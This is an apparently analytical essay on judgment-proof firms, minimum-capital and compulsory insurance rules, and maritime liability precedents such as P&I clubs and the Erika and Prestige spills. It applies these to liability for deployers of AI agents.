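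Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), built the model on which much of the later work rests. A firm does something that may cause an accident, and four quantities matter:

- x, what the firm spends on care
- p(x), the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises
- h, the harm an accident would do
- y, the firm's assets.

Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)·h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it causes. Under strict liability the firm owes h after an accident, but it can't pay more than its assets, y. If it cares only about its average costs, it will minimise x + p(x)·min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. The two sums are the same for a firm that could pay in full. A poorer firm ignores the harm it could never pay for, so it spends too little on care and takes up risky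 activities that cost society more than they are worth.

Suppose a firm's agent schedules deliveries of industrial chemicals, and a serious mistake would cost outsiders $10 million. The chance of such a mistake is 10% a year, but spending $300,000 a year on testing and human checks would cut it to 2%. Expected harm would fall from $1 million a year to $200,000, so the $300,000 would prevent $800,000 of expected harm.

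A firm with $1 million of assets would skip the checks, because they cost $300,000 and would reduce its expected payments by only $80,000, from $100,000 to $20,000. The checks become worthwhile when the fall in probability multiplied by the firm's assets equals their cost. This happens at $3.75 million of assets (0.08 × $3.75 million = $300,000), which is still less than the $10 million needed for full compensation.

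| Firm's assets | Pays for checks? | Firm's expected yearly cost | Victims' expected unpaid losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| $3 million | No | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| $5 million | Yes | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 million | Yes | $500,000 | $0 |

These figures rest on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort but doesn't use up the firm's assets. If the firm pays for the checks in cash, the threshold drops slightly, to $3.675 million, because an accident would have taken some of that cash anyway.

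A firm can take proper care and still make deliveries that do more harm than good. A firm with $5 million expects to pay $400,000 a year for checks and damages, while the full cost to society is $500,000. If the deliveries are worth $450,000 a year to the firm, it will go ahead even though that is less than the full cost. The firm with $1 million would go ahead if they were worth anything over $100,000.

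Shavell found that negligence law gives poorer firms a stronger reason to be careful. A firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under that rule, so the checks would remove its whole expected payment instead of four-fifths of it, and the threshold in the example would fall to $3 million. But courts have to decide what counts as reasonable care, which may be hard for a new kind of agent, and the victims of a careful firm get nothing.

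Insurance can make up for the missing assets. Suppose the law requires $10 million of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out and can verify the checks. The premium is then $1 million without the checks and $200,000 with them, so even the firm with $1 million would save $800,000 by spending $300,000 on checks. That firm would not buy the policy voluntarily, because insurance and checks together cost it $500,000 a year, while going without both costs it an expected $100,000.

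If the insurer can't see how much care a firm takes, it charges the same premium either way, and the firm has less reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could then make accidents more likely. Without insurance, a firm with $5 million would pay for the checks to protect its own money. Once fully insured, it would drop them, and the chance of an accident would rise from 2% to 10%, although victims would receive full compensation.

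### Minimum capital or compulsory insurance

Legislators who want registered companies to be able to pay damages can require them to have either minimum assets or liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two.

A minimum-capital rule keeps out the firms with the fewest assets, which would also be the least careful. In Shavell's model, it doesn't change the behaviour of the firms it admits, because it doesn't change their assets. But it also excludes some firms that would do more good than harm. For example, a start-up with $2 million in assets might run deliveries worth $3 million a year and, even without checks, do only $1 million of expected harm.

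Shavell concludes that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. A firm whose assets almost equal the harm takes nearly as much care as it should, so excluding it prevents very little damage and may sacrifice a useful business. If firms can easily raise more capital, the best minimum is higher, because it excludes fewer of them.

An insurance requirement admits a firm with little capital if it can pay the premium. Shavell finds that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. But a badly chosen insurance requirement can still do harm by excluding people who can't afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than it costs. This exclusion matters less for businesses that can borrow against expected profits.

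When insurers can't observe care, either an asset minimum or compulsory insurance may be better, depending on whether it matters more to control who takes part or how they behave. In an example from Shavell, care makes no difference, and each participant has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100 and gains either 5 or 15. An asset minimum of 50 discourages those who gain only 5, but it also excludes poorer people who would gain 15. Compulsory insurance costs each participant 10, which also deters those who gain only 5 but lets those who would gain 15 take part if they have assets of at least 10.

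When care matters a lot, an asset rule may be preferable because it leaves the owner's money at risk. Insurance weakens the incentive to take care, even for someone an accident would bankrupt anyway. Shavell imagines a person with $200,000 who faces a possible liability of $1 million. After paying a $30,000 premium, the person has only $170,000 left to lose.

These results depend on whether care reduces the probability of harm or its size. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed that it reduces the size and found that a complete ban on judgment-proof individuals could then be best. Many precautions for agents, such as caps on an agent's spending or number of requests, also reduce the size of the harm.

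The case for financial requirements also depends on who gets hurt. Shavell thinks they tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers, who can allow for the risk when they buy. That is a reason to design a capital or insurance rule to protect strangers like the clinic.

### How owners keep money out of reach

Owners can choose how much wealth to leave in the company that takes the risks. In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki predicted that large American businesses would increasingly put their assets in one entity and their risks in another, because computers had made the necessary record-keeping cheap.

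In one of LoPucki's examples, a manufacturer's finance subsidiary borrows from a bank to buy the debts that customers owe the manufacturer. The manufacturer pays most of the cash from the sale to its shareholders. When someone injured by its products wins a judgment, the manufacturer has little left except its shares in the subsidiary, and the bank has first claim on the subsidiary's assets.

Courts can pierce the veil, but LoPucki reports that a shortage of capital alone is almost never enough. In a study of 1,583 published opinions, Robert Thompson found that courts pierced it in about 26% of injury and similar cases within corporate groups, compared with 31% of such cases overall. The clinic would face similar odds against the wholesaler if country B's courts behaved like American ones.

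Borrowing can also defeat a minimum-capital rule that counts only a company's assets. A company with $3.75 million could borrow $3.5 million against its assets and pay the money out to its owner, leaving claimants with $250,000. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, found that firms would borrow too much in this way. In their model, paying victims before lenders stops the excessive borrowing but leads to poor incentives. They prefer a rule that gives lenders priority only up to a fixed amount. The Delaware draft avoids the simplest version of the problem by subtracting a company's debts from its assets.

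In *Corporate judgment proofing* (1998), White examined the accounts of American public companies and called LoPucki's story "fictional". Their secured debt was not rising as a share of assets. The typical company owned about $1.75 for every dollar it owed, and between 1981 and 1995 companies did not significantly change how much liability insurance they carried. But Schwarcz points out in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999) that these accounts combine each parent with its subsidiaries, so they can't show whether a particular subsidiary lacks assets.

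Schwarcz also thinks LoPucki is wrong, but for a different reason. A company that sells its assets to an unrelated buyer gets cash for them, so claimants lose nothing until the company pays the cash out. Such a sale can bring a large tax bill, bad publicity and personal liability for those involved. The buyer also has little reason to help. Schwarcz accepts that a parent and its own subsidiary are more likely to cooperate, but argues existing law already makes this unattractive.

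White and Schwarcz make a good case about large established companies, which would have to dismantle a business to become judgment-proof. The wholesaler, however, can start with an empty company for very little money and rent everything the agent needs. White also thought that few private companies could do enough damage to create a serious social problem, but that is less reassuring when a company with $10,000 can run thousands of copies of an agent on rented servers.

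In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman propose that when a company can't pay for harm it did to outsiders, its shareholders should owe the unpaid amount in proportion to their holdings. Shareholders would then no longer gain by taking assets out of a company to avoid paying for such harm. If a fire at a hotel left the company with $200 million in damages it couldn't pay, an investor with 5% of the company would owe $10 million. Shareholders would still have limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers, who can protect themselves.

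Proponents of making shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings argue that the rule would not ruin the stock market. California had such a rule until 1931, and its industry grew anyway. But large claims by injured people outside the company were rare in that period, so California's experience is little evidence of how well the rule would work after a modern disaster.

One reply is that owners would find a way round this rule too. In Schwarcz's summary, LoPucki draws on the law professor Joseph Grundfest to argue that claimants would struggle to find thousands of small shareholders, and that investors could hold their shares through foreign companies whose home courts would not enforce the claims. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that a country which kept limited liability could become home to many poorly funded companies doing dangerous work elsewhere. A shareholder with little money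 could also escape the claims through personal bankruptcy. Unlimited liability would work much better against the wholesaler, which is the only shareholder and has property in country A.

### One ship, one company

Shipowners have long used the device that worries LoPucki. An owner with ten ships will often form ten companies, each with one ship, so that someone with a claim against one ship cannot collect from the other nine. New York taxi owners did much the same. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), an injured pedestrian sued a man said to control ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court held that the company's lack of capital was not enough by itself to make him personally liable.

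Maritime law adds a second protection, limitation of liability, which caps what an owner owes even if the owner could pay more. Under the main international convention, the cap depends on the ship's size and is currently roughly $9 million for property damage by a ship of 10,000 gross tons. The owner loses this protection only by personally causing the loss, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that such loss would probably result.

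In Shavell's model, a cap on liability has the same effect on incentives as a shortage of assets. A shipping company worth $1 billion whose liability stopped at $3 million would skip the $300,000 checks, just as a firm with only $3 million in assets would. Shipowners defend the cap by arguing that insurers can only promise to cover a known maximum. In exchange for the cap, oil pollution law also lets claimants recover up to that amount from the registered owner without proving fault.

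Claimants have one powerful remedy, arresting the ship itself. A court in a port where the ship calls can hold it until someone provides security for the claim, usually a guarantee from a bank or an insurer. If nobody does, the court can sell the ship. The claimant does not have to find out who controls the owning company. Victims of a collision also generally rank ahead of the bank that holds the mortgage.

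The *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and polluted the British and French coasts. American law capped an owner's liability at the value of what survived the wreck, so the owner asked a US court to limit this to $50, the value of a lifeboat. But the company owned another tanker, the *Lake Palourde*. The British government had it arrested in Singapore, and the French government later did the same in Rotterdam. The two governments eventually settled for £3 million.

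Most countries allow the arrest of a sister ship only if it has the same owner, so arresting the *Lake Palourde* would have failed there if a separate company had owned it. South Africa also lets a claimant arrest a ship owned by a different company under the same control. An equivalent rule for agents would let the clinic claim against every company the wholesaler had set up for its agents.

### The *Erika*

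On 12 December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two in a storm off Brittany. It was almost 25 years old, flew the Maltese flag and carried about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Nearly 20,000 tonnes escaped, and oil reached about 400 kilometres of the French coast. The wreck was worthless, so claimants had no ship to arrest as security for their claims.

The registered owner was Tevere Shipping, a Maltese company whose only ship was the *Erika*. Two Liberian companies held Tevere's shares, and Giuseppe Savarese, an Italian shipowner based in London, controlled both companies. A separate firm under Antonio Pollara managed the ship from Italy. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship as fit to sail. The oil came from the French company Total, whose Panamanian subsidiary had chartered the ship for the voyage.

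Under the international convention on oil pollution, Tevere was strictly liable but could limit its liability to about €13 million. It had to carry insurance for that amount, and victims could claim directly from the insurer. A second convention provided a fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, which raised the total available to about €185 million. The insurer and the fund together paid victims around €130 million, far more than an empty company could have paid. Nearly all of it came from the fund, which paid regardless of who owned the ship.

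The French state and many local authorities and associations wanted more, and joined a criminal prosecution. In January 2008 a Paris court convicted Savarese, Pollara, RINA and Total of causing pollution. It fined Total €375,000 and held the four jointly liable for €192 million in damages. Corrosion had weakened the ship, and Total had accepted it after an inspection under its own vetting system. The court found that Total had done this carelessly, given the ship's age and frequent changes in who managed and maintained it. Total appealed, but paid the claimants about €171 million, most of it to the state.

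The appeal depended on a rule in the convention meant to direct claims to the registered owner. The rule protects charterers, among others, from pollution claims unless they acted intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result. In 2010 the appeal court upheld Total's conviction and raised the damages to about €200 million, but ruled that Total was in substance the charterer and did not have to pay them. On 25 September 2012 France's highest court reversed the ruling that Total did not have to pay, holding that the company had been reckless in the required sense and was liable along with the others.

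The courts thus looked beyond a single-ship company, its shareholders and a Panamanian subsidiary, and held liable a company that could pay, Total. Shavell's work suggests that making a richer party liable improves safety most if that party can observe or control the care taken. Total could do so, since it had inspected ships and could refuse them. But its vetting system also exposed it to liability. A company that never inspected the ships it hired might have been harder to blame, so a rule based on control can discourage inspections.

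The case took almost thirteen years and relied on a prosecution, a wealthy state and a defendant with its headquarters in France. The clinic would have none of these advantages. Its position would be closer to that of the fishermen and hotel owners who claimed from the fund.

### Two registers with different minimums

Suppose one register requires $3.75 million of capital from any company whose agent schedules chemical deliveries, and a rival requires $1 million. Assume that tying up capital costs a deployer 5% a year, and that a deployer at the threshold chooses to pay for the checks.

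| Yearly cost | $3.75 million minimum | $1 million minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | $300,000 | $0 |
| Expected damages the company pays | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of capital | $187,500 | $50,000 |
| **Deployer's total** | **$562,500** | **$150,000** |
| Victims' expected unpaid losses | $125,000 | $900,000 |

The deployer saves $412,500 a year by moving to the rival, and victims' expected unpaid losses rise by $775,000. The rival could charge a $100,000 fee and still be much cheaper.

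The stricter register might try to keep its customers by lowering its minimum slightly. If it lowered the minimum to $3 million, a company holding exactly that amount would no longer find the checks worthwhile, so a cut of one-fifth would make accidents five times as likely. The increase is this sharp because the example allows only two levels of care. In Shavell's full model, care declines gradually as assets fall.

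The right minimum also varies from agent to agent. Suppose the wholesaler could spend $1,000 a year to limit its agent's web requests, cutting the chance of a $60,000 loss from 10% to 1%. Its company would have a financial reason to do this only if it had more than $11,111 to lose, and it has $10,000. A slightly higher minimum would be enough to induce care for this agent, while $3.75 million would be far more than needed. Hansmann and Kraakman expect regulators to lack the information to make such distinctions and to settle on minimums that suit the smallest and safest firms. Agents gain new abilities so quickly that even a good minimum might soon be too low.

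Hansmann and Kraakman also explain why the place of registration should not decide how much victims can recover. If it did, Delaware could attract companies by capping their liability at, say, $5,000 per accident, at the expense of victims elsewhere. They would hold both the company and its owners to the law of the place where the harm happens. Under that rule, the clinic could ask a court in C to hold the wholesaler liable for the company's debt, regardless of B's law on shareholders.

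A foreign court might still refuse to enforce the judgment, so they suggest requiring companies from such countries to post a bond or prove they have insurance before doing business. The amount, perhaps a high multiple of the company's local sales, should cover the most damage it is likely to cause. The main purpose of the requirement would be to make registration in those countries unattractive. Country C could likewise require a large bond from a company registered in B, and a much smaller one, or none, if the wholesaler agreed to pay whatever its company could not.

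## Whether insurers would make deployers careful

In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance makes a firm careful if the insurer can see what precautions the firm takes, and may make it careless if the insurer cannot. The effect of a law requiring deployers to insure their agents would therefore depend on how well insurers supervised the deployers. Shipping has about 170 years of experience with insurers that are owned by their customers and so know them unusually well.

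### How shipowners came to insure each other

In the early nineteenth century, shipowners in many British ports belonged to "hull clubs", whose members paid for damage to each other's ships. According to West P&I's *150th Anniversary*, the clubs declined as Lloyd's competed for this business. Meanwhile, Parliament was making shipowners liable for more kinds of harm. Shipowners' Club's *Our history* describes an Act of 1846 that let dependants of people killed by improper navigation sue the shipowner, and one of 1847 that let harbour authorities recover the cost of damage to their installations. Neither hull clubs nor ordinary insurers covered these claims. UK P&I Club's *Self starters* explains that collisions increased rapidly as steamships came into use.

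Lloyd's would not insure liability to third parties because the losses were too volatile, so shipowners founded the first protection club in 1855 to insure each other. Parliament had created some of these liabilities nine years before anyone insured them. This offers some reassurance to legislators who fear that AI liability cannot work until insurers are ready. But shipowners could adapt existing clubs, and deployers have nothing similar.

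Members of the early protection clubs shared claims in proportion to tonnage, so an owner with 2% of a club's tonnage paid 2% of each claim. Modern clubs are still non-profit, but they set a separate premium, known as a call, for each member:

1. Before the policy year starts on 20 February, the club estimates its claims and sets each member's annual call, taking account of the member's ships and past claims.
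2. If claims exceed the estimate, the club can demand a supplementary call. If there is money left over, it can return some to members.
3. A member who leaves still owes any further calls for years the club has not closed, unless it pays a "release call" to end that liability.

A club can also refuse to insure a ship. Clubs generally require a ship to comply with the flag state's safety rules and to hold a certificate from an approved classification society, a private body that inspects ships' structure and machinery. A club may send its own surveyor to an older ship before accepting it, or to any ship after a serious claim. If the surveyor finds defects, the club can restrict cover until the owner repairs them.

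Members have reason to want strict entry rules because they pay for each other's accidents. A $1 million claim costs each member $100,000 in a club of ten equal members, but only $200 in a club of 5,000. Few members of the larger club would bother to watch the others, so it depends much more on its managers and surveyors.

The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) makes it difficult for an operator with a bad record to switch clubs. The new club must ask the old one for the operator's record before quoting a price, and it cannot accept the ship if the operator refuses consent. An operator that commits to the move by 30 September can get any price that is not "unreasonably low". After that date, if the new club undercuts the old one, the other clubs usually give it less help with large claims.

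The agreement treats ships under common ownership, control or management as one fleet, even if a different company operates each ship. A single-ship company may keep assets away from claimants, but it does not hide the owner's claims history from the clubs. If AI insurers adopted the same rule, the wholesaler in the invented case could not get a clean record by forming another company in B, but the insurers might need permission from competition authorities to exchange records and restrict discounts. The European Commission exempted the clubs' agreement from competition law in 1985 and again in 1999, then closed a further investigation in 2012.

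### How the clubs share large claims

A single accident could bankrupt a club, so in 1899 six clubs agreed to share claims above £10,000. Their successor, the International Group, has twelve member clubs, which insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage (UK P&I Club's *Enclosed Space Entry*). A Chinese insurer, China P&I, applied to join in October 2026.

The table shows who pays for a claim in the 2026/27 policy year, according to *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year arranged through the International Group* (2025) by Gard, one of the twelve clubs.

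| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The ship's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through a shared pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mainly outside reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate "overspill" policy |

For a $400 million claim, the ship's own club would pay the first $10 million, the pool $90 million and the reinsurance programme $300 million. The Group's own insurance company in Bermuda keeps part of the reinsured risk. The clubs would have to share any amount above the reinsurance. Marsh's *The Pooling Agreement* (2025) put the theoretical maximum at $8.9 billion for the previous year. Cover for oil pollution stops at $1 billion.

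Owners pay for the reinsurance according to the size and type of their ships. This year the owner of a container ship of 100,000 gross tons pays $102,370, and the owner of a dry-cargo ship of the same size pays $57,510. The rate for container ships rose by 15% while the rate for crude-oil tankers fell by 8%, because the Group adjusts each category for its past claims. But a careful owner of container ships pays the same rate as a careless one, so any reward for being careful has to come through the club's own premium.

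In the 2024/25 policy year the clubs spent $108.50 on claims and expenses for every $100 of premium, although investment gains helped raise their free reserves to a record $5.95 billion (Georg Duncker (2026)). At the 2026 renewal they asked members for 6% more premium on average. Every club except Gard also raised its standard deductible, the part of each claim the member pays itself, according to Lockton's *P&I renewals*. Higher deductibles make owners pay more for small accidents.

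### How law made the insurance compulsory

For about a century, shipowners bought P&I insurance mainly to protect themselves. Governments concluded from the *Torrey Canyon* spill that victims needed protection too. The tanker was carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil when it hit a reef in March 1967. Britain and France got some money by arresting the owner's other ship, but no treaty required the owner to carry insurance, and claimants generally had to prove fault.

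In 1969 a conference convened by the IMO's predecessor adopted the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage. It made a tanker's registered owner strictly liable for pollution, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. In return, it capped the owner's liability at 2,000 gold francs per ton of the ship's size and 210 million francs overall, then about $14 million. The cap did not apply if the owner was personally at fault. Later amendments raised the cap and made it harder for claimants to overcome.

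The convention also required insurance, or another financial guarantee, for every ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo. This works as follows:

1. The insurer, usually a P&I club, confirms to the flag state that it covers the ship up to the cap.
2. The flag state issues a certificate, which the ship must carry.
3. Countries that have joined the convention must make sure that tankers using their ports have this insurance, wherever the ships are registered.
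4. After a spill, victims can claim directly from the insurer up to the cap.

The insurer can use the defences the owner would have had, except bankruptcy. It can also refuse to pay if the owner caused the pollution by wilful misconduct. But it can't refuse because of other disputes with the owner, such as an unpaid premium. To cancel the cover early, it must give the authorities three months' notice, so an owner can't lose its insurance without their knowledge while the certificate still looks valid.

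A similar law for agents would let the dental clinic collect from a solvent insurer without proving that the wholesaler was careless, and the $10,000 in B would no longer matter. The clinic would still have to find out whose agent had caused the damage. The certificate would also be only as reliable as the insurer behind it, and some tankers in the shadow fleet sail with doubtful insurance.

Later treaties extended compulsory insurance well beyond oil tankers:

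- The 2001 convention on bunker oil covers pollution from a ship's own fuel and applies to ships of more than 1,000 gross tons.
- The 2007 convention on wrecks covers the cost of locating, marking and removing them, for ships of 300 gross tons or more.
- Amendments made in 2014 to the Maritime Labour Convention require insurance or similar security for seafarers whose employers abandon them, and for death or long-term disability at work.

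### The *Prestige* and the "pay to be paid" clause

On 19 November 2002 the *Prestige*, a tanker carrying 70,000 tonnes of fuel oil, broke in two and sank off Spain. It was 26 years old, flew the Bahamian flag and belonged to a Liberian company. More than 63,000 tonnes of oil escaped, according to La Región's *Reino Unido reconoce a la aseguradora del Prestige su derecho* (2026). The London P&I Club insured the owners and managers for up to $1 billion per incident.

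The international conventions provided about €171.5 million, including the owner's share of about €22.8 million, but the damage was far greater. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the captain and the club to pay more than €1.5 billion to Spain, France, authorities in Galicia and 269 other claimants (Insurance Journal, 2018). The policy had a limit, so the Spanish judgment against the club in 2019 was for about €855 million.

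The club has resisted paying that sum because of two clauses in its policy, described in the Court of Appeal's *Kingdom of Spain v. The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association Limited* (2024). One requires disputes to go to arbitration in London. The other, known as "pay to be paid", makes the club liable only after the owners and managers have paid their full liability out of their own money.

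The second clause makes little difference to a solvent shipowner, which can pay the claimant and then ask its club for the money. It matters a great deal when the shipowner lacks the money to pay. Suppose the wholesaler's company in B had bought a $1 million policy with this clause. It owes the clinic $60,000 but has only $10,000, so it can't pay in full and the insurer owes nothing. The clinic recovers at most $10,000, the same as if the company had no insurance.

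The 1969 convention stops insurers using the clause against pollution victims, but only up to the convention's cap. To claim more than the cap, Spain relied on a Spanish law that lets victims claim directly from a wrongdoer's insurer. The club argued that anyone claiming under its policy had to accept the policy's terms. In 2013 a London arbitrator agreed and ruled that Spain and France had to arbitrate their claims and that the club owed them nothing until the owners paid. The English courts upheld the awards.

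Spain continued its case in its own courts and then tried to enforce the €855 million judgment in England. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal refused, because enforcing it after the arbitrator's ruling would violate English public policy. The judges said this outcome was just, since the clause bound both governments. In May 2025 the UK Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal, according to Law360.

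In 2019 the club had begun new arbitrations against both governments for suing in Spain instead of arbitrating. The arbitrators awarded it compensation equal to whatever the governments collected under the Spanish judgment, plus costs (Debevoise 2025). The Court of Appeal set this compensation aside, partly because it could have unpredictable effects in other countries.

On 28 October 2026 the UK Supreme Court recognised the club's right to compensation. The ruling did not fix an amount, according to El Español's *El Supremo de Reino Unido reconoce el derecho de la aseguradora* (2026). If the final sum follows the arbitrators' approach, Spain would gain nothing by seizing the club's assets elsewhere, because it would owe the club €1 million plus legal costs for every €1 million it collected.

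*La última sentencia del Prestige blinda a la industria* (González, 2026) reports that British insurers and shipowners celebrated the ruling. Law360's *Insurers Gain Route To 'Neutralize' Hostile Foreign Judgments* says the ruling gives London insurers greater protection from claimants who ignore arbitration clauses and sue abroad. Twenty-four years after the spill, Spain has little prospect of collecting the €855 million its own courts awarded.

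Legislators can prevent this outcome. Britain's Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 disables "pay to be paid" clauses when the insured is insolvent. For marine insurance it does so only for death and personal injury, but that exception would not cover an ordinary AI liability policy. Other countries have different rules, so a law requiring AI insurance should let victims claim directly from the insurer and bar the insurer from using either kind of clause against them. Without those provisions, country A's $1 million requirement could be worth very little to a stranger.

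### Whether insurers reduce accidents

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the case for insurers as private regulators. An insurer saves money when its customers have fewer accidents, and it sees claims from many customers. It can charge careful customers less, inspect their premises, advise them on safety and refuse to cover dangerous practices. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often have better information than government officials and stronger reasons to use it, since a badly priced policy costs them money.

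Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) are much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. Insurers can profit from risky customers if they charge enough, so they don't necessarily need to make anyone safer. Supervision costs money, and competitors can copy a safety measure that one insurer has paid to develop. A customer may also choose an insurer that asks fewer questions. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce risk, but think scholars have exaggerated how often and by how much.

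If an agent has a 10% yearly chance of causing a $60,000 loss, a limit on its web requests might cut expected claims from $6,000 to $600. An insurer would then spend $500 to check that the limit is in place. If the chance were only 1%, the same limit would cut expected claims from $600 to $60, and a $500 check would leave the insurer only $40 better off. Insurers will therefore tend to supervise large or dangerous deployments and charge the rest a premium without supervising them. A test that could check thousands of agents automatically would lower the cost per agent, which could make smaller deployments worth checking too.

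P&I clubs avoid some of the problems Abraham and Schwarcz describe. They have no outside shareholders to profit from higher premiums, their agreement discourages undercutting, and the International Group shares safety knowledge among its members. For example, it has produced an animation about the danger of suffocating in enclosed spaces on ships. This is evidence that clubs try to prevent accidents, but not that the animation reduces them.

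Oil spills have become much rarer since insurance became compulsory. The tanker industry's pollution body, ITOPF, counted about 79 spills of more than seven tonnes a year in the 1970s and about six a year in the 2010s. But ships also got double hulls and better navigation equipment in those decades, and ports inspected them more often, so the fall in spills doesn't show how much the insurers contributed.

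Comparing club-insured ships with others also would not show whether clubs make owners more careful. Clubs turn away some of the worst ships, so their members would have fewer accidents even if no club persuaded an owner to repair anything. Turning a bad ship away makes the sea safer if the ship then has to stop trading, but not if its owner finds a less demanding insurer.

The *Erika* and the *Prestige* are evidence against the idea that clubs keep dangerous ships off the sea. Both were old tankers carrying heavy fuel oil, and both had cover from International Group clubs. The clubs learned from the two losses and agreed on structural surveys for older tankers in that trade, but only after the oil had reached the coast.

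The way clubs share claims may also weaken their interest in preventing disasters. In a $1 billion accident, the ship's own club pays only the first $10 million and its share of the next $90 million. In a $5 million accident, it pays the whole claim beyond the deductible. An AI insurer that relied heavily on reinsurance would likewise have more reason to prevent everyday mistakes than catastrophes.

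The best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from petrol stations. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White's *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) studied underground fuel tanks in the United States over 14 years. When a state closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks, station owners had to rely on private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Leaks became more than 20% less frequent. This shows that risk-based premiums can change what owners do. It doesn't show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones, because the study compared private insurance with a public fund that charged everyone much the same.

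Car insurance seems to have made drivers less careful. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) used data from American states from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. They found that having more insured drivers led to more deaths on the road.

These findings fit Shavell's model. An insurer can ask how old a tank is and whether it has a leak detector, but for most of that period it couldn't watch how someone drove. Agents could be more like the tanks than the drivers, because software can record every action and an insurer can require access to the records. But a tank changes slowly, whereas a deployer can give an agent new instructions, new tools or a different model in an afternoon, so an insurer that inspected it once a year would know little about the agent it was insuring.

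### What AI insurance would need

The clubs can share claims because their members run similar risks. The pool excludes activities that are not "mainstream" enough, such as some offshore work (Steamship Mutual's *Non Poolable Covers*). The Swedish Club's *B.4 Club Rules and the Pooling Agreement* explains that a club cannot ask the others to share a payment that they would refuse their own members. An agent that collects prices and one that schedules chemical deliveries are too different to share a pool on equal terms, but insurers could group agents by task, so this condition is partly met.

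A more serious difficulty is that agents can fail together, whereas ship accidents mostly happen one at a time. Even for ships, Gard lists special limits for malicious cyber-attacks and pandemics, which could affect many ships at once. Its reinsurance with no cap on total payouts covers these risks only up to $750 million per claim, well below the $2.35 billion available for most others. If one faulty model caused a $1 million claim against each of 4,000 insured deployers, the total would be $4 billion, about two-thirds of the combined free reserves of all the P&I clubs.

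AI insurers lack the long loss records that P&I clubs keep on each operator, and time alone may not solve the problem. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers often control data breach investigations to keep the findings confidential. They may discourage written reports, so the insurer that pays the claim doesn't learn why the breach happened. AI insurers could require a full incident report before paying, but deployers would worry about claimants obtaining it.

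No mutual insurer whose members monitor each other exists for deployers, and they would be unlikely members of one. There are many of them, they work in unrelated industries, and they would not want competitors examining their agents. Developers of the most capable models are a better fit because there are few of them and they understand each other's technology. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes their fear that one operator's accident could close the whole industry. Their mutual insurer considers the inspection ratings when it sets premiums. AI developers may have a similar fear, but a mutual insurer for developers would supervise deployers only indirectly, through its members' terms of use.

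A cap on losses is the easiest condition to meet, since AI insurers already sell policies with fixed limits. But a limit on each policy does not cap what an insurer could lose if thousands of policies paid out together. To cap that loss, the insurer would have to limit total claims from one model or incident, and victims would then have to share whatever was available. Oil pollution law reduces the shortfall for victims by adding a fund on top of the owner's insurance, but AI has no such fund.

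Private certificates for agents exist, but no country requires an agent to show proof of insurance before it can act. It would be technically simple for an agent to present a signed certificate naming the insurer, the coverage limit and the expiry date. A hosting service could then check with the insurer in a fraction of a second that the policy was still in force. As with agent IDs, it is harder to give services a reason to check and a way to recognise agents that don't identify themselves.

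Legislators could begin with the riskiest agents, for which supervision is most likely to pay for itself. A $10 million policy for agents that schedule chemical deliveries would give an insurer good reason to test them, inspect their records and insist on human checks. For a price-collecting agent with a small expected loss, insurance would mainly ensure that a victim like the clinic was compensated. The agent's deployer would probably take more care if the policy had a large deductible, as P&I club policies do, provided the insurer had to pay the victim in full and then recover the deductible from the deployer.

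## Whether open ship registries lowered standards

In the invented case, Country B won business by requiring little of deployers. Ship registers have competed for customers for about a century. Critics say this competition pushes every register to lower its standards towards those of the least demanding one, while shipowners reply that the largest open registers now have good safety records. The evidence differs for safety, wages and taxes.

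### How owners came to choose their flag

American shipowners began moving ships to Panama's register around 1920. In 1922 United American Lines moved two passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Rodney Carlisle's history of open registries, *Sovereignty for Sale* (1981), describes more lasting attractions. One American owner of the time said the main advantage was relief from constant boiler and hull inspections and from rules on the crew's quarters and food. The owner paid Panama a dollar a ton to register and ten cents a ton each year.

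The United States government came to find Panama's ship registry useful. A 1939 law kept American-flag ships out of the European war zone, but American companies could still use Panamanian-flag ships to supply Britain.

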